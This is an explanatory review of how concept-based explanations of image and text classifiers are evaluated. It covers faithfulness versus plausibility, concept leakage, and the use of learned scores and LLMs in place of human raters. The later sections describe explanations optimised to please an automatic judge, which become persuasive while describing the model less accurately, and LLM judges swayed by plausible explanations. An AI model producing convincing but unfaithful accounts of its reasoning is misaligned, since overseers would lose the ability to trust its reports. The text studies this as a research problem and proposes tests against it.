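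Tests without participants help explain why the warning mattered. TCAV could detect reliance on the tag or the stripes if the researchers tested that cue as a concept, though it was less able to detect the blur. When they tested only ordinary concepts, the scores for the normal and spurious models were not significantly different. A reader would see a sensible list of medical concepts for both models, but even if every score were accurate, the spurious model's list would omit the feature that decided its prediction.

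Heatmaps, by contrast, often highlighted the cue even when the model didn't rely on it, so someone looking for a hospital tag might see one highlighted and wrongly conclude that the model relied on it.

Cardozo, Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute the broader conclusion and argue that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues, but that new techniques are needed to use this information. So even if the information is there, people may not find it by looking at the explanations.

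### Do accurate models use sensible features?

One objection is that a sensible explanation is more likely to be true, because most accurate classifiers must use real features of the things they recognise. A classifier could hardly be right 95% of the time without them.

This argument has some merit, since we would expect a good bedroom classifier to use beds. But it changes the Bayesian example only slightly. If the classifier uses sensible features for 95% of its predictions instead of 80%, raters will accept 91% of the faithful explanations. If they accept 60% of the unfaithful ones, a favourable verdict raises the probability of faithfulness to 0.60 instead of 0.57. If they accept 95% of the unfaithful ones, a favourable verdict still lowers the probability.

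Accuracy is also weaker evidence that a classifier uses sensible features than it seems. If a hospital marks its radiographs with a tag and most of its patients have the same condition, a classifier that reads the tag will do well on test images from that hospital. Its accuracy will fall only on images from elsewhere.

Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, showed that the plausibility of a model's explanations can change while its accuracy stays the same. They took a simple handwritten-digit classifier whose exact calculations are visible and changed its weights so that the top left corner of the image, where there is never any writing, contributed most to every class. This raised every class's score by the same amount, so the predictions did not change and accuracy stayed at 79.51%. A standard plausibility measure, which checks whether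 the most important pixel is on the digit, fell from 100% to 0%.

This shows that accuracy doesn't guarantee a plausible explanation, but the example is contrived. A pixel that raises every class's score equally doesn't affect which class the classifier chooses, so an explanation of why it chose 7 over 1 could reasonably leave the pixel out. The hip-fracture network is a better reason for doubt because nobody designed it to have a hidden cue.

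### Concept bottleneck models and leakage

A concept bottleneck model computes its prediction from the concept scores, so the list of the concepts' contributions is the actual calculation. Kumar and Ahuja write that merging the explanation and the model removes the need to check faithfulness. If so, only plausibility needs testing, and human raters are the right people to test it.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a claim of inherent interpretability needs testing like any other. The calculation may be exact, but the explanation also depends on whether a score called "bed" measures beds.

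One way this can fail is concept leakage, in which a concept's score carries information about the class that has nothing to do with the concept. Suppose a network has to tell bedrooms from furniture shops, and both contain beds. During training, it may learn to give "bed" a score of 0.97 in bedrooms and 0.93 in shops. The last layer can then calculate:

score for "bedroom" = 100 × bed − 95

The result is +2 for the bedroom and −2 for the shop. A rater sees a bed in both cases, but the model's decision depends on a difference of 0.04 that reflects some other feature, perhaps price tags, which the explanation omits.

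Leakage is most likely when the researcher trains the concept scores and the final prediction together, because training then favours concept scores that carry any information useful for the prediction. Leakage can also be built into the training targets. In the concept bottleneck for text by Sun and colleagues, the targets for a concept depended partly on the true label, so a score for "Engaging podcasts" could reflect that a review was favourable even if it mentioned no podcasts.

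The closest experiment, in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), examined a different kind of model, a text classifier with two parts. The first part selects some words, and the second makes a prediction from those words alone, so researchers had considered the selected words a faithful explanation. But the first part could pass the answer to the second through the positions of the selected words, for example by choosing words near the start of favourable reviews.

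Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether the positions of the selected words alone could predict a model's decision, by training another classifier on them. On film reviews, this classifier was right 69% of the time for one model, compared with 50% for guessing. It was right 54% of the time for a method that separately trains the part that selects words and the part that makes the decision. The positions therefore contained information about the decision, though this doesn't prove that the part making the decision used it.

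They also describe a case in which the selected word looks reasonable. A review calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but says the reviewer was "disappointed" that it was so short. Suppose the first part has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, but also to select words that people would select. It could pass only "disappointed" to the second part, which would predict "negative". A rater would approve of the explanation, but replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the prediction.

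The names may also be wrong from the start. Jacovi and Goldberg cite earlier work on networks assembled from named modules, which found that a module's behaviour can differ from what its name suggests. The results on bird photographs raise a similar concern about bottleneck models, which often use these bird concepts. If a network can barely detect some of the concepts but recognises the species well, the concept scores may contain other information. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested separate linear classifiers rather than a trained bottleneck, so their results are a reason to check a model for this leakage but don't prove that it occurs.

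Researchers can test for leakage without raters. They can round each concept score to 0 or 1 and see how much accuracy the model loses, though rounding also removes legitimate information about how clearly a concept is present. They can also alter something the concept shouldn't depend on, such as the price tags in a photograph when the concept is "bed", and see whether the concept's score changes.

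### Plausibility as a goal in itself

Another objection is that explanations are for people, so an accurate explanation is useless if nobody can understand it. Dembinsky and colleagues include plausibility among the qualities of a good explanation because it helps people accept and interpret one. Pinto and Paquette consider plausibility necessary for understanding, but they think a useful explanation must also be faithful.

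Jin and colleagues reply that people can understand an explanation without finding it plausible. Their example is a classifier that recognises a bee by the flower it sits on. A heatmap that highlights part of the flower is confusing. Adding a label that describes the flower makes it clear what the classifier used, even though a flower is a poor reason to call something a bee. Named concepts are particularly good at making an implausible reason clear, as when an explanation gives "snow" as the reason for "husky".

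In their later paper, Jacovi and Goldberg add an ethical argument. People want an explanation so that they can understand how a model reached its decision and judge whether the steps make sense. A developer who optimises explanations to be plausible is trying to persuade them instead. If the decision is wrong, such an explanation is closer to a lie than to an innocent mistake.

Jin and colleagues also argue that plausibility alone can't make a person and a model more accurate together than either is separately. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time and the person 70%. The person accepts 90% of the model's answers, whether they are right or wrong, and otherwise relies on their own judgement. Together they will be right 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 70% = 79% of the time. This weighted average can never exceed the model's 80%.

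If the person instead accepts 95% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, and is right 70% of the time when they reject an answer, the total rises to about 86%. Explanations therefore need to be more convincing when the model is right than when it is wrong. The proof assumes explanations alone determine which answers people accept. In practice, people also use their own knowledge, so they may catch some mistakes even when the explanations are equally plausible for right and wrong answers.

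Plausibility is a legitimate criterion once other tests have shown that an explanation is faithful. A model often has several explanations that are about equally accurate, and choosing the one people find easiest to follow does no harm. People's judgements can also help choose between models, because an odd but faithful explanation indicates a problem with the model. Pinto and Paquette suggest that such a model may have learned noise in its training data.

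*Towards Transparent AI* (2025) notes that if an explanation's faithfulness is uncertain, the fault may lie in the explanation method rather than the model. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) adds that visual inspection can't show which is at fault.

A developer can learn much more about a classifier from raters' verdicts when the explanations are known to be faithful. In the Bayesian example, the classifier uses sensible features for 80% of its predictions, and raters accept 95% of accurate explanations when the features are sensible and 20% when they are odd. If a rater calls a faithful explanation unreasonable, the probability that the classifier used sensible features for that prediction falls from 0.80 to 0.20. If the rater calls it reasonable, the probability rises to 0.95. But if the explanation method nearly always produces sensible lists, whatever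 features the classifier used, a developer who relied on these verdicts would favour the model whose explanations looked most sensible.

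## Replacing human raters with predictive models and language models

A study with people can compare only a few methods at a time, and researchers who change a method have to recruit people again. People also can't judge every intermediate version of a model while it trains. Researchers have therefore developed three kinds of automatic substitute. The first is a network that predicts how people would rate an explanation. The second is a formula that uses the words that activate a concept to estimate how readable the concept is. The third is a large language model (LLM) that acts as the rater, or as a user who tries to predict the classifier's output.

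LLMs can be much cheaper than human raters. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested concept-based explanations in 24,560 experimental settings, and the LLM cost about $7. One human judgement per setting would have cost almost $2,000 at the eight cents per comparison that workers earned in the label-free bottleneck study.

A model that imitates human raters perfectly will make their mistakes. If people can't tell from a list of concepts whether the list accurately describes the classifier, a network's predictions of their ratings won't show this either.

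### PASTA: predicting what people would say

Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, collected a large set of ratings and trained a network to predict them. They call both the dataset and the score PASTA. The dataset covers 1,000 images, seven classifiers and 20 explanation methods, of which 14 produce heatmaps and six produce lists of concepts. Many methods work with several classifiers, which gives 46 combinations, only eight of them concept-based.

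Twenty-four people in India, aged 19 to 37, rated the explanations from 1 to 5 after a training session. Five of them rated each of 21,100 explanations on six questions, for a total of 633,000 ratings. The first question was "Is the provided explanation consistent with how I would explain the predicted class?" The others were about whether the explanation could be trusted, was easy to understand, and could be understood by people of any background, and how much it changed when the researchers altered the image slightly or strongly.

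Heatmaps got better ratings than concept lists on every question except the one about strong alterations. This contradicts the research that Ramaswamy and colleagues cite, in which people preferred concepts. But the format may not explain the difference in ratings, because the heatmaps and the concept lists explained different classifiers.

The concept lists also had restricted vocabularies. The vocabulary for indoor scenes had only 80 types of object, including elephants and fire hydrants but not windows or carpets. The 15 concepts for monuments included "serliana" and "lobed arch", which are unfamiliar to most people. A better vocabulary might have narrowed the gap.

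Fifteen of the raters also wrote down what made them recognise the class. They gave slightly higher ratings to concept lists that shared more words with their own reasons. PASTA's ratings therefore partly measure plausibility, in the sense of agreement with what the rater already believes.

#### How the score works

The PASTA score uses a vision-language model, which turns pictures and text into comparable lists of numbers. For a heatmap, the input is the photograph with the heatmap drawn over it. For a concept-based explanation, the input is a sentence that lists the top 15 concepts in order of importance. A small network then uses these numbers and the predicted class to predict the rating that people gave most often. Training penalises the network for being far from the right rating and for ranking explanations in the wrong order.

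The network scores concept lists without receiving the photograph, so a list that begins "bed, couch, TV" gets the same score for "home or hotel" whether or not the photograph shows a bed. The human raters saw the photograph, so they could notice a listed concept that wasn't in it.

Kazmierczak and colleagues tested the score on images and combinations of method and classifier that were not in the training data. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The table shows the version that did best on the first question, alongside the agreement between a single rater and the most common rating.

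| Question | PASTA score | Single rater |
|---|---|---|
| Matches my own explanation | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| Can be trusted | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| Easy to understand | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Understandable to people of any background | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| Changed after a slight alteration | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| Changed after a strong alteration | 0.17 | 0.80 |

The score predicts moderately well whether an explanation matches people's own reasons, but poorly whether they find it easy to understand. The comparison somewhat favours the human raters, because each rater's own answer helped determine the most common rating. Comparing each rater with the other four would give a lower figure. But the test was also easier for the network than it could have been, because it did not always involve a new heatmap method. The same method could appear in training with one classifier and in the test with another.

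Kazmierczak and colleagues also compared the score with an earlier benchmark of three heatmap methods and describe the rankings as consistent. The same method ranks last in both, but the order of the other two differs. RISE is well ahead of GradCAM in the earlier benchmark, while GradCAM is very slightly ahead in PASTA (3.150 to 3.113).

### Readability: do the words belong together?

People usually find a concept easy to understand if the words that activate it have something in common. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to measure the readability of concepts in language models without human raters.

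They run a large amount of text through the model and find the words that activate a concept most strongly. They then remove each surrounding word in turn to see which ones affect the activation most. An embedding model turns each of the important words x into a list of numbers, e(x), so that words with similar meanings have similar lists. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

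similarity of x and y = e(x) · e(y) ÷ (|e(x)| × |e(y)|)

A concept is assumed to be more readable when the words it responds to are more similar. One high-scoring concept responded to "north", "west", "east" and "South", while a low-scoring one responded to "carbohydrates", "radiation" and "musician".

Li and colleagues also measure readability on the output side, using the words the model becomes most likely to produce when they strengthen the concept.

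#### Testing the measure itself

They tested these measures with methods from measurement theory, which separates reliability from validity. A measure is reliable if it gives similar results when repeated or used on different texts, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to. Four of the measures they considered were not reliable enough. One of these had an LLM summarise a concept, then predict from the summary how strongly new text would activate it. Its results varied too much between runs.

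To test validity, three people rated the readability of 200 concepts from 1 to 5, and their ratings agreed well. The table shows the rank correlation of three measures with these ratings. A correlation of 1 means that the measure and the ratings put the concepts in exactly the same order.

| Measure | Human ratings, input side | Human ratings, output side |
|---|---|---|
| Word similarity, input side | 0.70 | 0.24 |
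| Word similarity, output side | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| LLM summary and prediction | 0.67 | 0.12 |

On the input side, the formula is about as good as the LLM, which cost around $1 per concept. It also handles far more text than the LLM could process at once.

The low correlations between the two sides matter because people usually name a concept after the examples that activate it. A concept with a readable name may therefore have an effect on the model's output that is much harder to describe.

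Similarity between words is also only one kind of pattern. People might easily notice that all the words are surnames, or that they all come just before a question mark, even if an embedding model puts them far apart. Li and colleagues recommend the measure for sorting large numbers of concepts but still advise human evaluation for more rigorous work. Sorting by readability would do little to select faithful concepts, because measures of readability and faithfulness had correlations of only 0 to 0.3.

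### ConSim: an LLM as the user

ConSim tests whether a concept helps someone predict what a model will do, which the readability formula doesn't test. It uses forward simulation with an LLM in place of a person. Poché and colleagues used text classifiers, such as one that infers a person's occupation from a short biography.

The LLM first reads a description of the task and a list of the concepts that matter for each class. In some versions, it then sees example texts with the classifier's predictions and the concepts behind them. Finally, it predicts the classifier's output for new texts, which are shown without explanations.

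The researchers compared six sets of concepts. One was simply the network's own units. The other five came from methods that describe the activations as mixtures of patterns:

- Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) only adds patterns together and never subtracts them.
- A sparse autoencoder uses only a few patterns at a time.
- Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for patterns that vary independently.
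- Principal component analysis (PCA) and singular value decomposition (SVD) pack as much information as possible into the fewest patterns.

In another control, the LLM got no explanation. The table shows how often each set of concepts led to better predictions than this control, with a tie counting as half a win.

| Concepts | Rank | Wins against no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| NMF | 1 | 65% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2 | 57% |
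| ICA | 2 | 57% |
| The network's own units | 4 | 53% |
| No explanation | 5 | – |
| PCA | 6 | 47% |
| SVD | 7 | 44% |

PCA and SVD did worse than the no-explanation control. NMF's lead is less secure than its rank suggests. It beat the network's own units only 53% of the time, and it was tested on only two of the five classifiers because it requires non-negative activations.

#### What the LLM may have learned

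When the prompts used real class names, explanations made no significant difference. The LLM could apparently classify the texts itself and assume that the classifier would agree. The researchers therefore replaced names such as "surgeon" with "Class_0", and then explanations clearly helped.

But the anonymous labels create another problem, because an explanation can help just by revealing what they mean. In the versions without example predictions, an LLM that gets no explanation can only guess what "Class_0" means. If an explanation links it to "surgery" and "scalpel", the LLM can infer that the class is probably surgeons and classify the texts as before. A stock list of typical words for each occupation might help just as much, even if the classifier ignored those words, so it would be a useful control.

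Poché and colleagues repeated part of the study with two other LLMs, also from 2024, and NMF came first each time. They cite earlier evidence that LLMs and people tend to lead to similar conclusions in such tests, but acknowledge there is "no actual proof" that people would produce the same ranking.

People might well rank the methods differently, because an LLM can process all of a long list of concepts. The researchers chose the number of concepts that worked best for the LLM, which was often very high, although they left the unimportant ones out of the prompts. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that people overlook many of the concepts in a long list.

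### LLMs as judges of explanations

An LLM can also rate explanations. In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had one play a role, such as manager or end user, and rate eight qualities of an explanation from 1 to 7. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with people's. None of the five explanation methods was concept-based, and the researchers don't consider the LLM a direct substitute for human raters.

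Faithfulness was one of the eight qualities. The LLM was given the type of model and the explanation method but not the model's calculations, so it could rate only how faithful the explanation seemed.

Other studies from 2026 also tested LLM judges on explanations that weren't lists of concepts. Their agreement with people depends on the question:

- In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), LLMs judged explanations of software failures. They agreed well with 12 people about causes and suggested actions, but less well about whether an explanation was brief enough.
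- *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.48 between people and LLMs on whether a plan for testing an explanation was sound. People also agreed less with one another on this, and the researchers dropped it as an official measure.
- In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026), most LLMs reached at best fair agreement with a legal expert. With only 30 documents, the researchers considered the agreement scores unreliable.

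The choice of LLM matters too. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), three LLMs rated how trustworthy explanations were. Two of them agreed closely (correlation 0.86), but the third had almost no correlation with either. None of the three LLMs' ratings correlated significantly with people's ratings. The highest correlation was 0.50 (p = 0.10), which implies only about 12 data points, so the study could easily have missed a real relationship.

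Even good agreement between LLM and human ratings can come from a shared bias. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) found that both people and LLMs rated longer explanations higher, with correlations of 0.46 and 0.51, so an LLM that only counted words would agree with people to some extent. Longer explanations may be more informative, but a comparison between methods should control for length.

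#### Asking about the outcome

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) compared LLM judges with an exact test instead of with people. Each judge received a request that a system had denied, along with an explanation of the denial. It rated whether the reasons were true, and whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the request allowed.

The study reports how often a judge would rate a randomly chosen good explanation above a randomly chosen bad one, where guessing would score 50%. Judges asked whether the reasons were true scored only 54–56% at telling accurate explanations from inaccurate ones. The best judge scored 97% when asked whether acting on the explanation would work, though another scored only 67%. A specific question about consequences can therefore work much better than a general one about correctness, but researchers need the exact test to find out which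 judge to use.

For a concept-based explanation, the equivalent question might be whether the prediction would change if the bed were removed from the photograph. This question is probably harder for an LLM to answer, because an image classifier doesn't follow written rules that the LLM could apply.

### Training explanations to please a judge

Researchers can use an automatic judge's scores to choose explanations or to train models that generate them. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), LLMs changed their verdicts on answers when only the accompanying explanations changed. Training on such verdicts could reward explanations for being persuasive.

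How much faithfulness changes when researchers pick explanations by their rating depends on how closely the two are related. Suppose a researcher generates 20 explanations for a prediction and keeps the one with the highest rating. If ratings follow a bell curve, the best of 20 will on average be 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If the relationship is roughly linear:

expected change in faithfulness = 1.87 × correlation between rating and faithfulness

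Kazmierczak and colleagues measured the faithfulness of their heatmaps by altering parts of the image and recording how much the prediction changed. The correlation between faithfulness and ratings on the first question was between −0.05 and 0.11, depending on the method of calculation. The chosen explanation would therefore be rated much higher, while its faithfulness would change by between −0.09 and +0.21 standard deviations.

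In their own experiment, they used the PASTA score to choose the best heatmap for each image. The chosen heatmaps had an average faithfulness of 0.063, compared with 0.058 across all methods. They conclude that explanations can become easier to interpret without becoming less faithful. This conclusion is reasonable when the score only chooses among heatmaps that other methods already derived from the classifier.

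#### When the score shapes the explanation

The risk is greater when the score helps to create the explanation. RISE hides random parts of an image, records how strongly the classifier still predicts the class, and builds a heatmap from the results. Kazmierczak and colleagues changed the weight that each pattern of hidden parts gets:

weight = λ × PASTA score + (1 − λ) × classifier's score for the class

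With λ = 0, this is ordinary RISE. Mixing the two scores made the heatmaps slightly more precise. With λ = 1, the heatmaps highlighted invented areas and left out others. The researchers had warned that this setting ignores the model's true behaviour. They also noticed that the PASTA score favours large heatmaps, so a method trained on the score could improve its rating just by highlighting more of the image.

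#### ECO-Concept: feedback during training

Sun and colleagues went further with ECO-Concept, the text classifier that learns its own concepts, and used an LLM's verdict to change the classifier itself. The process has four steps:

1. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, reads the ten texts that activate a concept most, with the relevant words marked, and summarises what they have in common.
2. A smaller LLM uses the summary to highlight the words in new texts that belong to the concept.
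3. Training reduces the squared difference between these highlights and the attention that the concept gives to each word. Concepts that matter more for the predictions count for more.
4. If GPT-4o finds no meaning in a concept, training pushes its attention towards zero.

The researchers repeated this until the summaries stopped changing, which took no more than three rounds. This gave more concepts a clear meaning on most datasets than the same extra training did without the LLM's feedback, and accuracy hardly changed.

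It is less certain that the feedback made the concepts clearer to people. An LLM also helped calculate some of the measures in this comparison, so training and evaluation were not fully independent. ECO-Concept did well in tests with people, but those tests compared it with other methods, not with the version without feedback.

Sun and colleagues checked the LLMs by asking people whether they agreed with the summaries and highlights, and the average ratings were between 4.1 and 4.6 out of 5. But people may accept a sensible summary when they see it, even if they would not have come up with it themselves. It would have been more informative to ask people to highlight the words on their own and then compare their highlights with the LLMs'.

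Training the classifier this way has an advantage over adjusting only the explanation. ECO-Concept bases its predictions on the concepts' attention, so feedback that changes the attention also changes what the classifier uses. If the classifier learns to rely on words that people would also choose, the explanation can be both clearer and true.

However, concept leakage is still possible because the network processes each word together with its context. The attention on "soup" could depend on whether "cold" appears nearby or on the tone of the whole review. The comparison measured accuracy and readability, which can't rule out leakage.

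### What would count as validation

A substitute for human raters needs to be tested on the kind of explanation it will judge. Tests of PASTA should report agreement for concept lists separately and keep every version of the tested method out of the training data. Researchers could also give the substitute a concept list from another photograph of the same class, much as Lee and colleagues gave people random concepts. PASTA would fail this test because it doesn't see the photograph.

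ConSim needs a study in which people and LLMs predict the same classifiers' outputs from the same explanations. Comparing only the final rankings would not be very informative, because with six methods the rank correlation would have to be at least 0.89 to be statistically significant. The study should also compare results across many classifiers and texts.

Having a judge rate Kumar and Ahuja's perfect and randomised explanations would show whether its approval is evidence of faithfulness, as it would for human raters.

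A judge that passes these tests may become unreliable once explanations are optimised for its score, so researchers should repeat the tests on the optimised explanations. They could train several versions with increasing weight on the judge's score, then measure that score, ratings from new people, and faithfulness, using a method for the last that relies on neither the judge nor the ratings. If the score rises but people's ratings don't, the optimisation is exploiting a weakness in the judge. If both rise while faithfulness falls, the explanations have become more convincing but describe the model less accurately. Sun and colleagues have already trained ECO-Concept with and without the LLM's feedback, so they could start with those two versions.
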